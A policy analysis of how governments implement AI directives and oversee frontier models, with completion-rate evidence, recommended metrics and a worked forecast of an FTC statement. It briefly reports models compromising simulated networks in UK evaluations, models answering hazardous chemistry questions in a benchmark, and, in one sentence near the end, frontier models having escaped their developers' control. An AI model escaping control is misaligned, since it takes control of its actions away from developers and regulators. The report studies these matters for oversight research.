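| December 2025 order on state AI laws | Fixed deadlines met | 1 of 4 (25%) | Little time for legally difficult work |
| June 2026 frontier-model order | Dated duties completed | Not established | Secrecy |
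| EU AI Act | Member states with both authorities ready on time | 1 to 6 of 27 | Slow national lawmaking; little pressure to hurry |
| UK action plan | Commitments the government says it has met | 38 of 50 (76%) | Harder actions left until last |
| British and Canadian registers | Systems disclosed | 125 and 409 | Size of the gap unknown |
| New York City hiring law | Problems found in the same 32 companies | Regulator 1, auditors at least 17 | Shallow checks; little expertise |
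| California inventory | High-risk systems reported | 0, then 8 | Agencies read the definition narrowly |

The measures differ too much to rank governments by these results. The last column is also a judgment. Most cases had several causes, and the officials who explained a delay were often the ones responsible for it.

### Skilled people and money

If shortages are the main cause, agencies with more staff and expertise should finish more of their work, and agencies should have more trouble with technical tasks than with simple ones. Research on federal rulemaking supports the first prediction. In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) combined data on more than 5,000 rulemakings under three presidents with personnel records and a survey of federal executives. Agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, even after Bednar accounted for the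 president's priorities and control over each agency.

Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, studied the office inside OMB that reviews agencies' draft regulations. Across more than 22,000 regulations, reviews took longer when the office was short of staff and overworked, and low capacity made it harder for presidents to speed up the rules they cared about most. OMB's late guidance held up much of the work under the early AI directives, and this finding makes a staffing problem at OMB plausible. The study doesn't show that OMB had such a problem, because it covers reviews of regulations, not OMB's own memoranda.

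Among the AI cases, New York's hiring law fits this explanation best, because the regulator had neither new money nor AI expertise. Other cases fit it badly. Much of the work GAO examined under Biden's order was due before most of the new AI specialists could have helped, but agencies still finished it. Many missed tasks also needed little technical skill. For example, the Defense Department was at least two years late with a charter, and most EU member states missed a deadline for naming regulators.

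Hiring is itself a task that governments can be slow to carry out. The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. Only 10 people had started by late May 2026, as Defense One reported. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the fuller record:

| Date | At work in agencies | Share of the 1,000 sought for the first cohort |
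|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 10 | 1% |
| June 2026 | About 60 | 6% |
| November 17, 2026 | About 500 | 50% |

OPM had already hired roughly 200 people in May, so about 95% had yet to start. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that getting recruits into their jobs took too long, and another official said that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said in July that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

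The growth from 10 to 500 in less than six months suggests that the May figure mostly reflected slow procedures rather than lasting weakness. But the total doesn't show how many of the 500 work on AI, or how many experienced technologists left government over the same period.

### Clear instructions

If drafting is the problem, agencies should respond better when an order says exactly who must do what. Kennedy (2014), in *‘Do This! Do That!’ and Nothing Will Happen*, tested this by tracing how 10 agencies responded to executive orders. A response meant that the agency published a final rule citing the order as part of its authority. Kennedy's own summary of the research, *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014), covers 1989 to 2011 and gives these probabilities of a response:

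| Content of the order | Probability of a response |
|---|---|
| Any order, on average | Just under 2.5% |
| Names the agency | About 8.5% |
| Asks for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Does both | More than 67% |

Kennedy counted only rules, and many executive orders don't call for one, so the 2.5% is not a success rate for executive orders in general. An agency could set up an advisory committee exactly as instructed and still count as unresponsive. The rise to 67% exaggerates the effect of good drafting. An order that calls for a rule is directed at the outcome Kennedy counted, and a president who writes such a specific order probably cares more about the result and follows up more.

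*Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) used the same kind of response to study 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004. Agencies were more likely to act when the instruction was specific and when they had the capacity to comply.

The AI cases show that clear drafting is not enough to ensure that agencies carry out a directive. Biden's order was more specific than the directives from Trump's first term, and its verified completion rate was far higher. But the December 2025 order also specified who was responsible and when the work was due, and agencies missed most of its fixed deadlines.

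Clearer wording also wouldn't help when a task depends on a document that another office hasn't written yet, such as Commerce's list of state laws. The drafters would have to allow for that document being late.

### Political will

If weak political will explains the gaps, agencies would be expected to neglect easy tasks as well as hard ones, and to speed up when their leaders press them. OMB's record fits this explanation, because it issued the AI guidance Congress required more than two years late but met Biden's deadline for similar guidance. The EU case also fits, because the governments that were late in naming authorities had a say in postponing the rules those authorities would enforce.

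Kennedy found that agencies responded less when the agency head's politics were further from the president's. The agency's general political leaning made no significant difference, which suggests that agency heads are a more likely source of resistance than career staff.

But appointing more loyalists doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Kennedy's data, agencies with a larger share of political appointees responded less often. Kennedy suggests that these agencies may have been less competently managed, but calls this speculation because the study didn't measure competence. Bednar found that presidents had trouble carrying out their plans in low-capacity agencies regardless of how much control they had. Bednar also warns that more presidential control can make it harder for an agency to hire experts.

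This research may help explain the December order. The president wanted it carried out, and his appointees led the Commerce Department, which missed two of the three deadlines. A staff shortage doesn't satisfactorily explain the missing list of state laws. If Commerce held the list back to avoid embarrassing Republican states, political will was much weaker in the department than in the White House.

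### Legal obstacles

If legal obstacles explain the gaps, they should delay duties that need new legal authority or invite a lawsuit, but not routine ones. The clearest example of such a delay is the Federal Trade Commission's overdue statement on state laws, since the agency had almost no decided AI cases to build on. The naming of national authorities in the EU is a partial example, because many governments had to pass a law first. But legal difficulty doesn't explain missing inventories, the late charter or the misrouted calls in New York.

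The law matters more after an agency has done its paperwork. Biden's reporting requirement for developers ended with the order it was based on. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in October 2026 has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A tracker could therefore show that agencies had met every federal deadline even though developers could still refuse officials' requests.

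### Work that nobody can see

If secrecy explains the gaps, auditors with access to records should find completed work that outsiders missed. GAO's audit changed four entries in the Stanford count of the early directives, and only one of them was completed work that outsiders had missed. Four entries are far too few to support a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that work outsiders can't verify is mostly finished.

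Secrecy has become more important since the June 2026 order on classified testing. That same month, according to news reports, the administration told the Commerce Department's model-testing center to stop publishing its findings. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers.

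ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, went too far in describing the center as having stopped publishing its research. NIST, the center's parent institute, lists several later items, including work on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai and a draft guide to evaluating how much AI adds to what people can do. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

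The center seems to publish less than it did. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked why it no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The later items on Z.ai's models also contain nothing about the center's tests of American models, which matter most for the voluntary framework that the June order created.

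### Three bodies that test or supervise models

Completion rates measure capacity indirectly. Staff, budgets, access to models and legal powers are more direct measures, though they don't show how well a government body uses what it has.

| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff | About 40 in its AI safety unit |
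| Money | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Not established |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Agreements with the major developers | Can evaluate models without the developer's consent |
| Power over developers | None of its own | No direct regulatory power | Can impose fines and restrict models' access to the market |

The UK institute's budget is estimated from two comparisons with the US center's. The Associated Press puts the US center's $10 million at about one eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for the US center in 2026, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It says the UK institute has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

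A small budget limits what an evaluator can find. In July the UK institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one. A poorly funded body could therefore meet every testing deadline and still report that a dangerous model is safe.

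Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, acknowledged to Congress in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would authorize $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, while a broader draft proposed $100 million. The $20 million would be about a quarter of the UK institute's budget.

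Who runs the center is unsettled, and money wouldn't fix that. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings. Others thought it could bring the center more influence and money.

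The British institute's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders needn't ruin technical work. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it was still publishing unwelcome results about leading models. But the institute has its own staff and budget, and a small center that loses three senior people has far fewer resources to draw on.

The US center can borrow some expertise from companies. Its partnership with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, began in February 2025, and Scale published the first resulting benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale gave about 30 frontier models 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.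 This is useful work on a serious risk, and the government chose the subject. But one benchmark took 20 months, and a government that relies on contractors for its tests still needs experts who can judge them.

### From inventories to frontier models

A government that fails to publish an inventory of its own AI systems may still be good at testing developers' models. An inventory requires hundreds of offices to find their systems, interpret a definition and fill in forms, while evaluating a frontier model requires a small group of specialists with access, computing power and time. British departments were slow to publish their algorithm records, but over roughly the same period the AI Security Institute tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers, according to the science department's annual report (DSIT). The US Commerce Department did not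 publish its list of state laws on time, but its testing center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington.

A simple calculation shows how little one missed inventory should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government can test frontier models well. Suppose also that 60% of governments that can do so miss an inventory deadline, and 80% of those that can't. After a missed deadline, the probability becomes:

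(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

These numbers are invented, but a missed deadline will always change the estimate little if capable governments often miss such deadlines too. A regulator's record of checking companies is better evidence. If 10% of capable regulators and 60% of incapable ones would overlook most of the problems that auditors later found in the same companies, then learning that a regulator had done so would lower the estimate from 50% to 14%. New York's audit is evidence of this kind, though it concerns a city department with no AI specialists and is weak evidence about national testing bodies.

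The UK institute has produced the strongest evidence that a public body can do the technical part of oversight. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and disclosing such errors makes an evaluator's results easier to trust.

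Transformer notes that the safety information OpenAI published on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published on its Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This is some evidence that the British tests find more vulnerabilities, but it is not conclusive, because companies choose what to publish and the US center may have reported its findings privately.

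Even a good evaluator can find that a model is dangerous but have no power to delay its release, or no way of knowing whether the developer fixed the problem. A body without legal powers can still reduce risk if developers act on its findings, as they often have reason to do with security flaws. Oversight matters most when a fix would be expensive or would delay a product, but that is also when such a body's influence is least certain.

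The American government has some power over developers, but has not connected that power well to its expertise. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took them offline. The testing center is part of the same department and seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier. According to Transformer, its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. The government could evidently act quickly and forcefully, but it lacked a settled procedure for turning test results into decisions.

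The government also lacks some powers by choice. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets it as an attempt to gain insight into advanced models without a formal approval process. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* likewise describes voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, and lists no enforcement powers. People who think regulation would do more harm than good may consider this the right design. It would be unfair to count the lack of a licensing system as a failure to implement one, but it still matters when estimating how much control the government has.

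There is a strong case for doubting governments' administrative reliability, because researchers and auditors in several places, using different methods, have found late or incomplete work on AI directives. There is moderate evidence that shortages of people and money are a major cause. The large studies of rulemaking suggest this, but few of the AI cases show whether the problem was a shortage or low priority. It is unclear whether AI directives fare worse than others, since Kennedy's results suggest that presidents' orders on any subject often get no formal response.

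The evidence that governments cannot evaluate advanced models is weak, and the UK institute's work shows that at least one can. Governments have mostly not tested whether they can make a developer fix a serious problem. The EU AI Office has the clearest legal power to require a fix, but by early December 2026 it had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their escaped models.

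## Metrics for forecasters and advocates

A completion rate is weak evidence of whether a government could make an AI developer fix a dangerous model, so forecasters and advocates need a few other measures alongside it. A good measure predicts how well a government will supervise developers, changes early enough to be useful, and is hard for officials to improve without doing the work. No available measure does well on all three criteria.

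### Seven measures to watch

The table ranks seven measures by how well they are likely to predict oversight of advanced AI. The order is a judgment based on the cases, and no study has tested it.

| Measure | How soon it moves | How officials could game it | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-performed checks: problems that auditors find and the regulator missed | A year or more | Restrict the auditors' sample or access | Reports by GAO, inspectors general and state auditors |
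| 2. Enforcement actions: fines, orders and forced fixes | A year or more | Bring many trivial cases | Court records; regulators' announcements |
| 3. Filled posts and money spent | Months | Count job offers, or relabel existing staff | OPM's workforce data; USAspending, the federal database of contracts and grants |
| 4. Survival: the share of outputs still in force after a change of government | Only after the change | Keep the name and drop the content | Federal Register; archived copies of agency websites |
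| 5. Verified completion, with bounds | Weeks | Publish thin documents | Federal Register; agency websites |
| 6. The gap between claimed and verified completion | At each official progress report | Claim less, or define "met" loosely | White House fact sheets or the UK dashboard, compared with an outside tracker |
| 7. Lag | The day after the deadline | Release a draft, or move the deadline | Federal Register; the Unified Agenda, a government list of planned regulations |

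Re-performed checks rank first because they test the ability to find problems in a company's system, which oversight depends on. Enforcement, which ranks second, shows that a regulator will use its powers, but the number of cases also depends on how many companies break the rules. Staff and money rank third because Bednar's research links low capacity to unfinished rules. Verified completion ranks only fifth because a government can be slow with paperwork and still be good at testing models.

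Lag and completion, at the bottom of the table, are the best starting point for someone who wants early warning. They are weaker evidence, but they change within days or weeks, whereas New York's auditors published their findings more than two years after enforcement began.

The list omits some popular measures. A claimed completion rate is useful only alongside a verified one. The number of AI systems in an inventory can rise because an agency changed what it counts, as happened at NASA. Auditors can close a recommendation when an agency produces a document. An advocacy group with money for one new piece of evidence should probably fund a re-performed check, even a small one, because few others are doing them.

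### Base rates from outside AI

Agencies' record on AI deadlines looks poor, but it is not unusual. Legal scholars Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies met only 27% of the deadlines Congress set for federal rulemakings from 1988 to 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015) found that agencies met 47.4% of 2,684 deadlines between 1995 and 2014.

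The two studies cover different years, and Atherley's scoring was generous. For example, Atherley counted temporary rules as final ones and, if a record gave only the month, assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline was the 15th.

Compliance in Atherley's data also varied by year and agency. It was above 70% in 2000 but below 35% in 2011, when many deadlines from new health care and finance laws arrived together. The Environmental Protection Agency met 64.5% of its deadlines, while the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Transportation each met about 40%. A forecaster asking about one of these agencies should start from that agency's rate. Compliance tended to be higher in presidents' second terms, which is a slight reason for optimism about Trump's second term, though the data cover only three presidents.

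The government met one of the four fixed deadlines (25%) in the December 2025 order on state AI laws, which is near the bottom of the normal range. The comparison is rough because most of the older deadlines were for regulations, which take longer to write than a list or a policy statement. However, the order allowed only 30 to 90 days, while Congress usually allows a year or more.

Gersen and O'Connell, in *Deadlines in administrative law*, conclude that deadlines make agencies faster, but only modestly. The Congressional Research Service puts the gain at about 100 days, compared with an average of 511 days for a rulemaking. Agencies move staff from tasks without deadlines to tasks with them, which may account for part of the gain.

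The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, shows what happens after agencies miss their deadlines. The law required almost 400 new rules. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported the law firm Davis Polk's count for the end of 2011. The later figures come from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), the three-year (2013) and four-year (2014) reports that followed, and the firm's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

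| Date | Deadlines passed | Met with final rules |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 51 (25.5%) |
| July 2012 | 221 | 85 (38.5%) |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 (38.4%) |
| July 2014 | 280 | 153 (54.6%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 (77.5%) |

The 77.5% of deadlines marked "met" in the last row include some for rules that agencies finished late. Davis Polk called a deadline "missed" only if the rule was still unfinished on the date of the report, according to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011), so a late rule moved from "missed" to "met" when the agency finished it. Between July 2013 and July 2014, only one more deadline passed, but the number met rose by 46, so at least 45 of those 46 rules were late.

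The right base rate depends on the question. A reasonable starting point is 25% to 50% for "Will the agency finish by the deadline?" and closer to 75% for "Will it finish within six years?" The second figure should stay well below 100% because agencies never issue some of the rules that Congress requires, as *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* points out.

### When many likely steps make an unlikely whole

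In a 1973 book, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky offered a simple explanation of why programs with broad support can fail. They studied a federal jobs program in Oakland, California, and counted 70 agreements that it needed. If each agreement has a 95% chance and they are all independent, the chance of getting every one is:

0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 3%

Even if each agreement had a 99% chance of being reached, the program would have only about a 49% chance of success. This estimate seems too pessimistic, since many complicated programs do get carried out.

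Bowen replied that the steps are linked and that officials can try again. If each agreement has a 95% chance and officials get a second, independent attempt at any that fail, the chance of getting each one rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%. The chance for the whole program is then:

0.9975⁷⁰ ≈ 84%

Officials can also negotiate several agreements as one package. If a program needs ten packages and each has a 95% chance of being agreed, the chance of agreeing all ten is 60%. Early support from important people may win over the rest. Officials can also drop the parts that are hardest to agree on, but this produces a smaller program, as when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued broadband guidance that covered only part of its task.

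*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found that the paradox depends on the model's assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis, so neither 3% nor 84% is a forecast. The method is still useful because forecasters who apply it have to list the remaining steps and ask whether a failure at any of them would be final.

The Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on a national AI reporting standard within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list of state laws. If, for example, there is a 30% chance that Commerce publishes the list by the end of March 2027, and a 60% chance that the commission then acts on time, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, well below the 60% that a forecaster would give by considering only the commission.

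Failures can also cluster when steps depend on each other. When OMB was late with its memorandum on regulating AI, it delayed every agency that had to write a plan. A forecaster who treated the agencies' chances of being late as independent would have thought it very unlikely for all of them to be late.

### A worked forecast

The Federal Trade Commission's statement on state AI laws was due in March 2026 and was apparently still a draft in early December. It is a good test case because it can't have any effect until the commission publishes the final version.

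| Part of the question | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the FTC adopt a final policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems from December 7, 2026, through June 30, 2027? |
| Resolution source | The Federal Register or the FTC's own website |
| Yes | The commissioners adopt a final statement that explains when federal law preempts state AI laws, even if they have changed the draft in other ways |
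| No | Anything less, including a second draft, staff guidance, a speech, a withdrawal, or a final statement that leaves out preemption |
| Void | The FTC turns out to have adopted the statement before December 7 |

The source has to be official because secondary accounts disagree. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026) says the FTC issued the statement on March 11, the day it was due, but the FTC (2026) announced only a proposal, on July 1. The rule on drafts matters too, because *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) says the July proposal complies with the president's order. Without these rules, people could disagree about what happened when the question is resolved.

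Officials often make promises without rules for scoring them. The FTC promised a statement "very soon" but gave no date, and NTIA promised guidance "this summer" without saying whether a partial version would count, so nobody can score either promise.

The next step is to choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The on-time rates are no use here because the deadline has already passed. Overdue Dodd-Frank rules are a better match. In July 2013 there were 172 of them, and agencies finished about 45 (26%) in the following year. At that pace, the chance of finishing in the 6.8 months covered by the question is:

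1 − 0.74^(6.8/12) ≈ 16%

This is probably too low, because agencies had not even proposed many of those rules. Another possible class is regulations that an agency has already proposed. The Congressional Research Service cites a study in which half became final within 13 months, while a quarter took at least 41 months. If the chance of finishing were the same every month, the probability would be:

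1 − 0.5^(6.8/13) ≈ 30%

This figure is probably too high for proposals in general, because the study's timings exclude regulations that agencies abandoned. A starting point of 25% seems reasonable.

Several facts raise the probability that the FTC will finalize its policy statement. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance, and the law firm BCLP (2026) calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments at all. The FTC therefore has less work left than an agency finishing a regulation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the comments would help it "formulate a final policy". He was still in the job in September, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another law firm, notes that both votes for the draft came from Republican commissioners. The FTC may also have few comments to read. The Federal Register's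 entry for its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) showed 40 on July 20, though more probably arrived before the period closed on July 31.

Other facts lower it. Four months have passed since then with no sign of a final version, and Colorado has repealed the rules that were the draft's main example. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it conflicts with the First Amendment and exceeds the agency's authority. Chairman Ferguson may also have doubts. TechFreedom quotes his earlier complaint about agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". Companies and states can already see the FTC's position in the draft, so finishing it may not seem urgent.

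To combine these, it helps to use odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. Suppose the favorable facts multiply the odds by 2.5 and the unfavorable ones multiply them by 0.65:

0.33 × 2.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.54, and 0.54 / 1.54 ≈ 35%

The forecast is therefore 35%. The two multipliers are guesses, and someone who puts more weight on the White House's wish for a final statement could reasonably forecast 50%. The forecast should rise if the FTC schedules a vote, and fall if Ferguson leaves or there is no news by spring.

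### Grading the forecast

The Brier score, named after a meteorologist, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. For a forecast of 35%:

- If the FTC adopts the statement, the score is (0.35 − 1)² ≈ 0.42.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.35 − 0)² ≈ 0.12.

The score rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 35% can expect an average score of about 0.23 by saying so. If they say 10% to sound more decisive, their expected score worsens to 0.29.

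One result is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a 35% event should happen about a third of the time. Forecasters need an average score over many questions and a baseline to compare it with. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is easy to beat (lower is better). If agencies meet 27% of their deadlines, always answering 27% gives a score of about 0.20 and requires no knowledge of the individual cases. A forecaster who claims to understand AI policy should score lower than 0.20 on the same questions.

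The questions should also come from different directives. Three questions about the December order would partly test the same thing, because a court ruling against the order or a decision to revoke it could settle all three.

### Writing duties that outsiders can check

Advocates can make forecasting and auditing easier by influencing how officials write a duty. Stanford HAI lists "consider", "prioritize" and "streamline" among the verbs that make a duty hard to track. Yackee and Yackee (2016) found that agencies are more likely to issue a regulation when Congress requires one than when it only permits one. The verb also matters in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges usually read "shall" as a requirement and "may" as a choice, and people harmed by a delay can sue only over a specific action that the law requires.

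The June 2026 order on frontier models told the Department of Defense to "prioritize" the cyber defense of military systems within 30 days. Congress could write a checkable version of that duty:

> Within 180 days, the Chief Information Officer of the Department of Defense shall test the defenses of the 20 military systems most exposed to AI-assisted attack. The officer shall publish the number tested and send the names and results to the inspector general. If the officer has not published the number by the deadline, the inspector general shall publish it within 30 days, and the department shall not connect new AI agents to any of the 20 systems that are still untested.

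This version has a named owner, a date and a public output, and it keeps the sensitive details secret. Under the original, an outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether the department ignored the order or complied privately, so the new version has someone else issue a second publication if nobody replies. With the rewrite, the department might neglect every system outside the 20. Officials could also pick 20 easy ones, though the inspector general would have the list and could challenge it.

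The ban on new connections is a mild example of what lawyers call a hammer provision, a penalty that takes effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline. The Congressional Research Service gives several examples. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules would become final if it did not finish its rules within 24 months. The agency, which habitually missed deadlines, substantially met this one. Another law withheld part of certain offices' budget until an agency issued a rule.

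Hammers can also cause harm. A study of the food-label law found that the agency neglected other duties and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. Agencies may also avoid the penalty. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks safeguards, which is something like a hammer, but they can avoid it by deciding that a system is not high-impact. A hammer works best when outsiders can see whether the agency has triggered it.

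The other way to put pressure on an agency is to go to court. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80% of deadlines set by courts, compared with 47.4% of those set by Congress. For example, a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the federal workplace safety agency in 1993 to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic compound used in dyes. Little happened for almost a decade. In 2002 a court ruled against the agency, which then agreed to a timetable with two deadlines. It met both and finished the rule in 2006.

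The comparison probably exaggerates what courts can do. More than 500 of the nearly 600 court deadlines applied to the Interior Department and EPA, which have long experience of such cases. An agency that helps set its own timetable is also likely to choose dates it can meet. Executive orders usually say that they create no rights, so advocates who want a duty they can enforce in court generally need a statute.

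### Does tracking improve compliance?

Stanford HAI published its first tracker in December 2022 and reports that afterward "we began to observe more agencies fulfilling requirements", which it links to greater transparency and pressure. Several agencies posted inventories of their AI systems in the following months.

But GAO had been questioning many of the same agencies since April 2022, OMB issued new instructions for the inventories in early 2023, and the agencies had more time. Under Dodd-Frank, agencies kept finishing overdue work for years, so some improvement would have been likely with or without a tracker.

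The Stanford researchers had also drawn attention to agencies' missing plans for regulating AI, but by September 2023 only one more of the six agencies that accepted the duty to write a plan had done so. Perhaps publicity works mainly when the missing item is easy to produce. An agency can take a list it has already sent to OMB and post it in an afternoon, but a regulatory plan takes lawyers and policy staff.

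Researchers could test whether a tracker makes agencies more likely to finish overdue work. Suppose they find 80 agencies that are each late with a similar document. They pick 40 at random, publish those agencies' names and contact them, and leave the other 40 alone for six months. If 20 of the first group (50%) and 12 of the second (30%) have finished by then, tracking may have raised completion by 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15, so the researchers would want to repeat the test. Delaying publicity for half the agencies is a drawback, but a small team often has to work in batches anyway.

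Congress is likely to add pressure in 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how agencies handle AI. The firm thinks lawmakers will ask the Commerce Department's testing center which models it has evaluated and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

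More scrutiny may not lead agencies to finish more work. *A Race for the Regs* argues that deadlines spur agencies more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, which will no longer be the case. Hearings could still raise the verified completion rate by revealing work that agencies had already finished. For example, if an agency finished a task in August 2026 and a subpoena reveals it in March 2027, the verified rate rises in March. Trackers should therefore record both when an agency finished each task and when the evidence became public.
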